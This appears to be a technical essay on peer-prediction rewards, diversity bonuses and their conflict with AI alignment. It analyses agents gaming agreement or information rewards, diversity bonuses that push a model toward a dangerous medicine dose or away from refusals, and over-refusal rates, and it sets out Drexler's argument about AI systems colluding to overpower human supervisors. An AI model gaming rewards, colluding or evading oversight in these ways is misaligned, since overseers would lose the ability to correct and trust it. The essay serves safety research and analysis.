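| Agent 2's strategy | Agreement | Mutual information | Total variation | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 90% | 0.531 bits | 0.40 | 0.20 |
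| Reverse a random 20% of answers | 74% | 0.173 bits | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Always say yes | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always say the opposite | 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If both agents always said yes, a reward for agreement alone would give them the maximum, but all three of these measures would give them zero.

The truth serum also rewards shared information. Kong and Schoenebeck show that its expected information score equals the mutual information between a respondent's answer and the true shares, given another respondent's answer. In the texting example, this is 0.08 bits.

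### Relabelled reports and other assumptions

An agent that always reports the opposite of what it believes loses no reward, because its reports predict its partner's equally well. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the designer knows nothing in advance about how the signals are distributed, no truthful scheme can always reward honest reports strictly more than consistently relabelled ones. The designer can't tell reversed reports from honest reports in a world where yes and no have swapped roles.

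An earlier scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh penalizes a single agent that reverses its answers. The reward is the rate at which two agents agree on the same question minus the rate at which their answers to different questions agree. Honest agents get $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, and if one reverses its answers, the reward falls to $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$. But if both reverse their answers, they get 0.4 again. Kong and Schoenebeck consider such relabelling unnatural and risky, and point out that it takes as much effort as honesty. Their argument is less reassuring for AI agents that train together, since the Hanabi and Overcooked agents readily settled on arbitrary conventions.

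The theorem also requires the questions to be similar and appear in random order, so that an agent can't apply a different strategy to each kind. There must be infinitely many questions, so that the designer can calculate the joint distribution of reports exactly. Each agent must answer each question from its own signal alone, without coordinating that answer with the others. Honesty is strictly better than every strategy except relabelling only if at least one other agent is honest, $f$ is strictly convex, and the signals are sufficiently distinct.

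Getting a signal may also take effort, such as reading the question. An agent that makes no effort earns nothing, but effort is worthwhile only if enough other agents make it too. If every agent expects the others to guess, none has a reason to make the effort.

### How many questions the payment needs

With a limited number of questions, the designer has to estimate the measure. The truthfulness argument still holds if the estimate is unbiased, meaning the payment equals the measure on average. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that ordinary mutual information has no unbiased estimate from a finite sample, so a payment based on it has to be approximate.

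The determinant avoids this problem. The designer splits the questions into two sets and, for each set, makes a table counting how often each combination of answers occurs. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants. With two questions per set, a determinant is 1 if the agents agree on both questions and say yes to one and no to the other. It is −1 if they disagree on both, in opposite directions, and zero otherwise. In the example with 90% agreement, honest agents earn 0.16 on average. If agent 2 reverses a random 20% of its answers, the average falls to 0.058.

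Four questions are therefore enough for an unbiased payment, but the payment is very noisy. In this example, honest agents earn zero in 83% of rounds and occasionally earn −1.

Aznag and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can work with fewer questions, because the only measure with an unbiased estimate from three or fewer pairs of reports is always zero. With four or five pairs of yes/no reports, the determinant measure is the only nonzero measure with an unbiased estimate, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six or more pairs, there are others. Aznag and colleagues also derive the least noisy unbiased estimate of the determinant measure for any fixed number of yes/no questions.

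The determinant works less well when questions have more than two answers. It is zero whenever one row of the table can be calculated from the others, so if one agent never chooses one of three options, even honest agents earn nothing. Aznag and colleagues build another family of measures from scoring rules, which reward accurate predictions. One member works with any number of answers and needs fewer than three questions on average. But the number of questions varies from round to round, because no measure in this family can be estimated without bias from a fixed number.

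### Language models that grade each other's verdicts

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant to reward language models. One model answers questions, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether each answer is correct. A judge's reward is the product of determinants described above, summed over the other two judges. The code uses these rewards to adjust each judge's probabilities of saying "correct" and "incorrect", without changing the network's weights. It makes this adjustment ten times for eight tasks. The answering model is then rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the judges.

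The alternatives in the comparison rank the answers in other ways, such as by how probable the models find them, and then take a majority vote:

| Benchmark | Best judge alone, before | Best alternative method | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

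The first three benchmarks contain school-level science and general knowledge questions. GPQA has graduate-level questions with four options each, so random guessing is expected to score 25%. The final score on GPQA is still below that.

Much of the improvement came from weaker judges catching up with the best one. On ARC-Challenge, two judges rose from 57.2% and 59.8% to about 86%, while the strongest, Qwen2.5-7B, rose only from 82.9% to 85.0%. The group's majority vote still beat the best single judge's starting score by 4.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 8.0 on MMLU. But none of the alternatives rewards the same three judges for plain agreement, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the determinant contributed.

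The main experiments also don't test judges that try to game the payment. Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the judges to start near an honest policy and stay close to it, an assumption that excludes most kinds of gaming.

### Recognising two texts about the same source

Determinants need short reports that the code can count. For longer texts, Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use total variation. A language model acts as a critic and decides whether two texts come from the same source. Some pairs really do, and others combine texts about different sources. The estimate is

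$$\text{share of real pairs accepted} + \text{share of shuffled pairs rejected} - 1$$

The share of real pairs a critic accepts minus the share of shuffled pairs it accepts is a lower bound on total-variation mutual information, provided both shares are exact. A critic that accepts 90% of real pairs and 20% of shuffled ones gives a bound of 0.7. Total-variation mutual information can't exceed 1, and Robertson and Koyejo show that it avoids the severe limit on certifying ordinary mutual information, where each extra nat multiplies the number of samples required. However, once a critic can tell every real pair from the shuffled ones, the measure doesn't reward further shared detail.

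They tested the critic on nine datasets of translations and summaries and one of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each text, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading, and also served as the critic. They measured how often the critic rated a pair of faithful texts higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad text, where 0.5 is chance. On translations and summaries, the critic scored between 0.70 and 0.77, while the same model scored between 0.65 and 0.74 when it judged quality directly with the source in view. On scientific reviews, the critic scored only 0.54.

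Robertson and Koyejo also altered the surface of summaries of Reddit posts in four ways:

| Alteration | Critic's detection | Quality judge's detection | Change in critic's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 | |
| Changed letter case | 0.707 | 0.598 | +0.070 |
| Added tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | +0.077 |
| Padding with repeated characters | 0.759 | 0.649 | +0.029 |
| Inserted markers | 0.714 | 0.536 | +0.113 |

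The critic remained the better detector under every attack, but its raw score rose each time, though the rise from padding could be chance. An agent rewarded by this score would therefore have received a higher reward for inserting markers. The study measures existing texts and doesn't train a model on the score. Training would give the model many attempts to find such tricks.

The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because a summary is already a processed version of its source. In the theorem, the honest report is the agent's whole signal, which here would be the whole document. Copying more of the document into the summary can only raise the true mutual information, whether or not it improves the summary. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they didn't test agents that add as much detail from the source as possible, and that such agents could score well with texts people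 would find worse.

False texts can also share much information with faithful ones. Reviews with falsified results scored 0.893, almost as high as faithful reviews (0.901) and higher than human reviews (0.818). News summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories scored 0.623, close to human summaries (0.636). The critic did much better on summaries with altered facts, which scored 0.371.

### When agents share training data

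Mutual information between reports measures any dependence between them, including correlated mistakes. Language models' mistakes are correlated, so rewarding the models for shared information partly rewards shared errors.

Shared training data can lead an agent to report a less accurate answer than the one it worked out itself. Suppose two agents face yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and each can work out an answer that is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Both have also learned, from the same web pages, a popular belief that is right 70% of the time. Each earns 0.320 bits if both report their own conclusions, and 1 bit if both repeat the popular belief. If one agent then switches back to its own conclusion while the other keeps repeating the belief, the one that switches earns only 0.075 bits. This is consistent with Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem, under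 which reporting both pieces of information would earn the most. But here each agent can report only one yes or no, and the reward is higher for the piece of information that its partner also has.

Chen and colleagues assume that their judges' reports are independent given the truth, arguing that the judges process each question separately. But the models learned from the same data, so they can still make the same mistakes. One judge was the same Qwen model that wrote the answers, and another was a DeepSeek model distilled into a Qwen network. The gains in accuracy suggest that shared mistakes didn't dominate on these benchmarks, but if they had, the rewards alone couldn't have revealed it.

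Copied style is less of a problem in theory. If both agents end every reply with the same phrase, the phrase carries no information because it doesn't vary between questions. Shared style counts only if it changes with the question, as when both agents attach the same disclaimer to every medical reply. In practice, a critic may reward changes that add no information about the source. Changing the letter case in the same way throughout raised the score from Robertson and Koyejo's critic.

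A designer who knows what the agents have in common can exclude it by using conditional mutual information, just as conditioning on the truth excludes the dependence that the correct answer explains. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) includes a conditional version of f-mutual information among its tools for designing payments. In the example, grouping questions by the popular answer reduces the payment for repeating it to zero, while two agents that report their own conclusions still earn 0.262 bits. The designer has to identify the popular answer first, so this doesn't help with misconceptions that nobody has noticed.

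### Choosing the sign

Rewarding dependence between agents' reports makes sense when the agents have separate evidence and the main danger is that they will guess, or will distort or withhold what they know. Reviewers of the same paper are a good example, because the paper is the main thing their reports should have in common. If the agents are honest but were trained alike, the main danger is a mistake they all share, and the same reward reinforces it. The designer should then penalise any dependence that remains after conditioning on the true answer, which requires questions with known answers.

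A penalty on output dependence and a reward for shared information would cancel out if applied to the same reports. A designer worried about both dangers could address them separately, first using labelled questions to train or select judges that make different mistakes, then rewarding those judges for shared information on new questions. Hiding some labelled questions among the new ones would also expose judges that had reversed their answers or fallen back on a popular misconception, as long as the judges couldn't tell which questions were labelled.

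## Where rewarded difference conflicts with alignment

Alignment here means that agents do what their designers and users intend. Peer prediction can reward agents for a mistake they share, while a reward for difference can encourage them to abandon something they were all doing right. The cooks that blocked the plate dispenser and the language model that talked nonsense to its copies both earned rewards of this kind. The conflict can be more direct in language models because part of their usual training is meant to limit how much they change.

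### A bonus that cancels the penalty

When developers train a model on human preferences, they typically reward answers that people would rate highly and, as in GRPO, subtract a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model $Q$. The penalty limits how far the model can go in exploiting flaws in the reward. Suppose a designer treats the same reference as the consensus and adds a bonus for diverging from it. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and the bonus has weight $\lambda$, the policy $P$ maximises

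$$\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)] - \beta D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \lambda D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P[r(x)] - (\beta-\lambda)D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

so the bonus simply weakens the penalty. As long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, write $\gamma = \beta - \lambda$ and define

$$P^*(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\gamma}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\gamma\log Z - \gamma D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$, which is highest when $P = P^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference with every output reweighted by its reward, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes the reweighting more extreme.

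If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the model gains from diverging. KL divergence is a convex function of $P$, and a convex function over a set of distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, where one output has all the probability. A policy that always writes $x$ has a divergence of $-\log Q(x)$, so the winner is the output with the highest value of

$$r(x) + (\lambda-\beta)\log\frac{1}{Q(x)}$$

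For example, a user asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a medicine. It can give the correct dose (reward 1), tell the user to ask a pharmacist (0.5) or give a dangerous dose (0). With $\beta = 0.5$ and natural logarithms, the best policies are:

| Bonus weight $\lambda$ | Correct dose | Ask a pharmacist | Dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 0 | 80.6% | 19.3% | 0.2% |
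| 0.25 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A small bonus reduces variety, because the easiest way to move away from the reference is to concentrate on the answer with the highest reward. The switch to the dangerous dose comes at $\lambda = 0.744$, where that dose's improbability starts to outweigh the correct dose's reward. The values in the table don't show that the switch is approaching.

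When texts are long, $\lambda$ only has to exceed $\beta$ slightly for random words to outscore a sensible answer. The 100 unlikely words in the earlier example have an improbability of 691 nats. If a sensible answer has an improbability of 50 nats and earns 1 more in reward, the random words score higher once $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by about 0.0016.

Actual training may not reach the objective's optimum. Above $\beta$, every single output is a local optimum, so any small change away from it lowers the score. A model that starts out favouring the correct dose may well settle on it and never find the dangerous one. But the designer would then be relying on training to miss the optimum. It is safer to limit the size of the bonus and which outputs can receive it, as in the experiment on novelty against a frozen model, which gave a capped bonus only to correct solutions.

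A reward for differing from other agents is less dangerous, because identity information can't exceed $\log n$. Suppose $n$ agents have the same reward function, each with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, and the designer adds a bonus of weight $\lambda$ on their identity information. The average divergence from the reference equals the identity information plus the divergence of the group's mixture $M$, so the objective becomes

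$$\mathbb{E}_M[r(x)] - \beta D_{KL}(M\,\|\,Q) - (\beta-\lambda)I(K;X)$$

When the bonus's weight is below $\beta$, identical agents still score best. Above $\beta$, agents score best by dividing the possible texts among themselves so that no two ever write the same one. There are so many possible texts that the agents can do this while keeping $M$, the group's average behaviour, almost the same as it was after preference training.

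However, a group of agents can earn the full bonus at the same average rate of harm whether the harm is spread evenly or comes from one agent. If ten agents write harmful text 5% of the time on average, each could do so 5% of the time in its own recognisable wording, or one could do so half the time and the other nine never.

### Ten agents and one flaw

Which arrangement is safer depends on what the agents are allowed to do. Take ten agents that each have a 5% chance of being unsafe, perhaps because their training went wrong in some way that nobody noticed. The expected number of unsafe agents is half an agent in every row below, but the risks are very different:

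| How the flaws relate | At least one unsafe | Six or more unsafe | All ten unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.0003% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 2% chance of a flaw they all share, otherwise independent | 28% | 2% | 2% |
| All the same | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If each agent can do serious damage alone, for instance by leaking a password, copies are eight times safer than independent agents. If any one agent can stop a harmful action, independent agents are much safer, because the action goes ahead only when all ten fail. Independent agents are also safer under a majority vote. The middle row is probably more realistic than the first, since models share training data and mistakes. In that row, the chance that all the agents fail stays at 2% however many the designer adds.

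A designer can influence whether diversity is an advantage more by setting permissions than by training agents to differ. Diversity is an advantage when each of ten agents can veto an action and none can act alone. But vetoes also block harmless actions. If each agent wrongly objects to 5% of them, independently of the rest, the group blocks about 40%.

The calculation also assumes that diversity training leaves each agent's risk at 5%. If the training raised that risk to 10% and the agents' flaws were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe agent would rise to 65%.

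### Competing systems and collusion

The best-known argument for making AI systems diverse is that it makes it harder for them to collude, that is, to deceive people together. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people, and his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument. Collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they have similar histories and objectives, and when they communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier when they all know these conditions hold, and when the plan can survive one system's defection.

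Drexler argues that useful systems can have the opposite features for ordinary practical reasons. In such a system, several different models propose answers and others compete to find faults in them, so a single honest critic can foil a deception. Each model communicates only through limited channels and starts each problem with no memory of earlier ones. People choose among the proposals.

Critics reply that systems much cleverer than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. Suppose two systems have unrelated goals, and each gains 1 if it ends up in control and nothing otherwise. If they overpower their human supervisors and are then equally likely to take control, each has an expected gain of 0.5. Both get nothing if people stay in charge, so they have a reason to collude even though their goals are unrelated. That reason disappears only if the goals are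 exact opposites, so that each loses 1 when the other gains 1 and the expected gain is zero. Present training methods can't give models goals that precise.

Drexler answers that an AI system can be highly capable without having lasting goals, and a model that answers one question and keeps no memory has little to bargain with. This seems right for the systems he describes, but it is less reassuring for agents that work for days and keep notes, which developers also want to build. Limiting communication is also hard, since the cooks in Overcooked signalled to each other by moving plates.

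Difference is only one of Drexler's conditions, and by it he means different histories and opposed objectives. Two agents trained with a diversity reward can reach the maximum identity information even if they have the same history and objective and differ only in their punctuation.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, recommend a population of AI agents with different and partly conflicting values. They argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that the agents should therefore keep one another in check. In the supplementary information, they claim that the probability of every agent becoming harmful falls exponentially with the number of agents if the agents are independent and have orthogonal (unrelated) objectives.

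The claim is true under that assumption, and it appears in the last column of the table's first row. But it depends entirely on the assumption, and models' correlated mistakes are evidence against that assumption. The claim also covers only the chance that all the agents are harmful, while the chance that at least one is harmful rises as the population grows.

The impossibility proof also has a gap. It uses an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and settles down only if the program finishes. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish, so none can tell whether an arbitrary agent of this kind will settle down. But people can still prove things about a particular agent, such as one that can only answer yes or no. And if the argument did rule out guarantees for single agents, it would rule them out for a population too.

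The experiments were debates of up to 50 comments among models with assigned roles, such as putting people first or maximising efficiency. "Red" agents tried to push the others towards extreme positions. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude resisted harmful positions but were harder to correct, while open models changed their views more easily and expressed a wider range of them.

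A wide range of opinions in a debate is weak evidence that agents would restrain each other's actions. An easily influenced agent is as open to a harmful argument as to a helpful one. The index of opinion stability, like some other diversity measures, can register rewording as a change of opinion, because one component tracks changes in the complexity of each comment's text when encoded in binary.

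### Whether AI systems will be alike anyway

Some AI safety researchers expect advanced AI systems to be similar, whether or not designers want them to be. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one. Competitors will copy a method that has worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if developers use one system to help build the next, the new system may inherit the old one's flaws.

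If this is right, aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side, so there may be no aligned systems to restrain misaligned ones. Similar systems could also coordinate more easily, and a deceptive group could wait until it was strong enough to act all at once, which would give people less warning. On this view, aligning the first advanced system matters more than any later attempt to balance systems against each other.

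Other researchers object that systems can share an architecture and still differ in alignment, because developers fine-tune them on different data for different tasks. People are also built alike, but they often fail to coordinate. Even identical systems can conflict if each has selfish goals. Warnings could also come from a system too incompetent to hide its deception, or from people who discover it.

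Evidence from current models gives each side some support. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to harmful and harmless requests, found that behaviour was stable within model families, across generations and sizes. This is what you would expect if flaws carry over to successors. But the audit attributes the differences between families mainly to training after pre-training, rather than to architecture, which supports the objection about fine-tuning. It also found that models from several developers protected some groups of people less well than others, plausibly because their safety data all lacked examples of less prominent abuse, such as language aimed at disabled people. Different developers can therefore leave the same gap without copying each other's models.

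### Safety behaviour after diversity training

Safety training often aims for the same response every time. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes this as a conflict between purposes, because creative conversation benefits from varied responses. Refusals are the clearest case. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as formulaic, usually a fixed apology and a statement that the model can't help, with little connection to the details of the request. It suggests that later training can easily overwrite such a narrow habit. The paper examines this in tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it remains a hypothesis.

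A reward for distance between answers would discourage refusals. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a harmful request, of which seven are nearly identical refusals and one complies. Each refusal earns 1 for safety and has an average distance of 0.1 from the other answers, while the harmful answer earns 0 and has an average distance of 0.8. The harmful answer gets the highest total reward once the weight on distance exceeds 1.43. If the diversity training uses only mathematics problems, it never rewards a harmful answer, but a general habit of avoiding the most common response might still carry over to refusals.

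Whether diversity training changes safety behaviour is an open question. There seem to be no published measurements, and a brief search of preprints found none. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) says too little research has been done on making AI safe without making it homogeneous.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to run, but researchers would have to compare models trained on the same data with and without a diversity bonus, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can make models less safe even without one. Counting refusals would also miss differences in how harmful the answers are. In one of that paper's examples, two models both fulfilled a harmful request, but one answer was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic. A test also has to measure both how often a model refuses harmless requests and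 how often it complies with harmful ones, because the refusal audit found that the first rate is almost no help in predicting the second. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.16%.

### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

Designers don't have to reward difference at all if the variety they want comes from not knowing exactly what the user prefers. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single reward function with a probability distribution over several. The model writes $n$ answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, and the objective is

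$$\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n}\Big[\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max_i R(Y_i)\big]\Big]$$

For each possible reward function $R$, only the best of the answers counts.

Suppose half of users want a formal letter and half want a friendly one, and the model writes two letters for each user. If it always writes formal letters, it satisfies half the users. If it picks the style of each letter at random with equal odds, it satisfies 75% on average, because each user has a 75% chance of getting at least one letter in the style they want. A rude letter satisfies nobody, so writing one for variety doesn't increase the share of satisfied users.

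GX-Chen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary bonuses, using an example with three options, where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.5, choosing equally among the three scores 0.67 + 0.55 = 1.22, while always choosing A scores only 1. A model that wrongly chooses C a third of the time therefore scores higher than one that always chooses A. They make a similar criticism of methods such as Darling, which multiply quality by difference. A model that always chooses A scores zero because it has no variety, but one that chooses A and C equally often scores above zero because C makes A count as distinctive. However, the training update gives no direct credit to C, so this flaw in the ranking may do less harm in practice.

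In one experiment, a model was trained on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct solutions only within its own range of lengths. The trained model wrote solutions in all four ranges and was as accurate overall as with ordinary training. This variety is superficial, but it is what the designers specified. In another experiment, eight judges graded answers, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, depending on the setup. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with the new objective coped better with the bad judges than models trained on the average score or on more pessimistic scores, such as the lowest of the eight.

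The method is well suited to differences of taste, where every option is acceptable to somebody. It is riskier when the designer is unsure what is harmful. Suppose seven of eight judges reward a safe answer and one mistakenly rewards a dangerous one. Maximising the average score would lead the model to give the safe answer every time. By GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, the best policy under their objective gives the dangerous answer 12.5% of the time if the model writes two answers during training, and 34% of the time if it writes four. Lowering the dangerous answer's score from the other seven judges helps only a little, because only the highest score counts, so a terrible answer isn't penalised when a good one accompanies it. A user who receives just one answer has no good alternative if that answer is terrible. The mathematics experiments couldn't reveal this problem because a wrong answer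 there was no worse than a useless one.

### Telling agents to disagree

Telling agents to differ is simpler than rewarding them for it, and it lets researchers test whether different-looking answers help a group correct itself. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) gave groups of five copies of a model a false claim to discuss, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer. After four turns, each group received an authoritative correction. A group counted as recovered if its replies then included at least two expected keywords and a judge model judged that it had accepted the correction.

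In some groups, a message occasionally told every agent to find a different flaw in the consensus. The message came either at random or when the agents' embeddings had become unusually close together. Other groups had five fixed personas throughout, including a sceptic and one that focused on evidence. There were 31 claims and ten attempts at each, and the groups recovered in the following shares of cases:

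| Condition | gpt-4o-mini | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Dissent at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when answers were too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Fixed personas | 35.8% | Not tested |

The instruction to dissent clearly helped the GPT groups but did not help the Gemini groups, although answers became more varied in both. The difference between the effects on the two groups is too large to be chance. Using similarity to decide when to send the instruction was not significantly better than sending it at random times.

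Arman then had a model label 160 replies that followed the instruction. In 94% of the Gemini groups' replies, the agent kept the false claim and gave a new explanation for it. Agents in the GPT groups did this in 24% of replies and conceded that the claim was wrong in 49%. The agents could follow the instruction by disagreeing about why lemons supposedly cure cancer, and a reward for distance between embeddings would have rewarded them for doing so.

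The labels come from only 32 interventions, and gpt-4o-mini assigned them, judged recovery and was one of the two models under test. Since judges favour models like themselves, some of the gap may be bias. Such bias is less likely to explain why dissent helped only one of the models, because Arman compared each model with its own ordinary discussions. Some of the spreading out may also be a return to normal after unusually similar answers, though the random messages avoid that problem and led to the same pattern of recovery.

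Every discussion began with a false claim, so the test couldn't show how often compulsory dissent would lead a group to abandon a correct one. The fixed personas, the closest match to an identity reward, made the GPT groups less likely to accept the correction.
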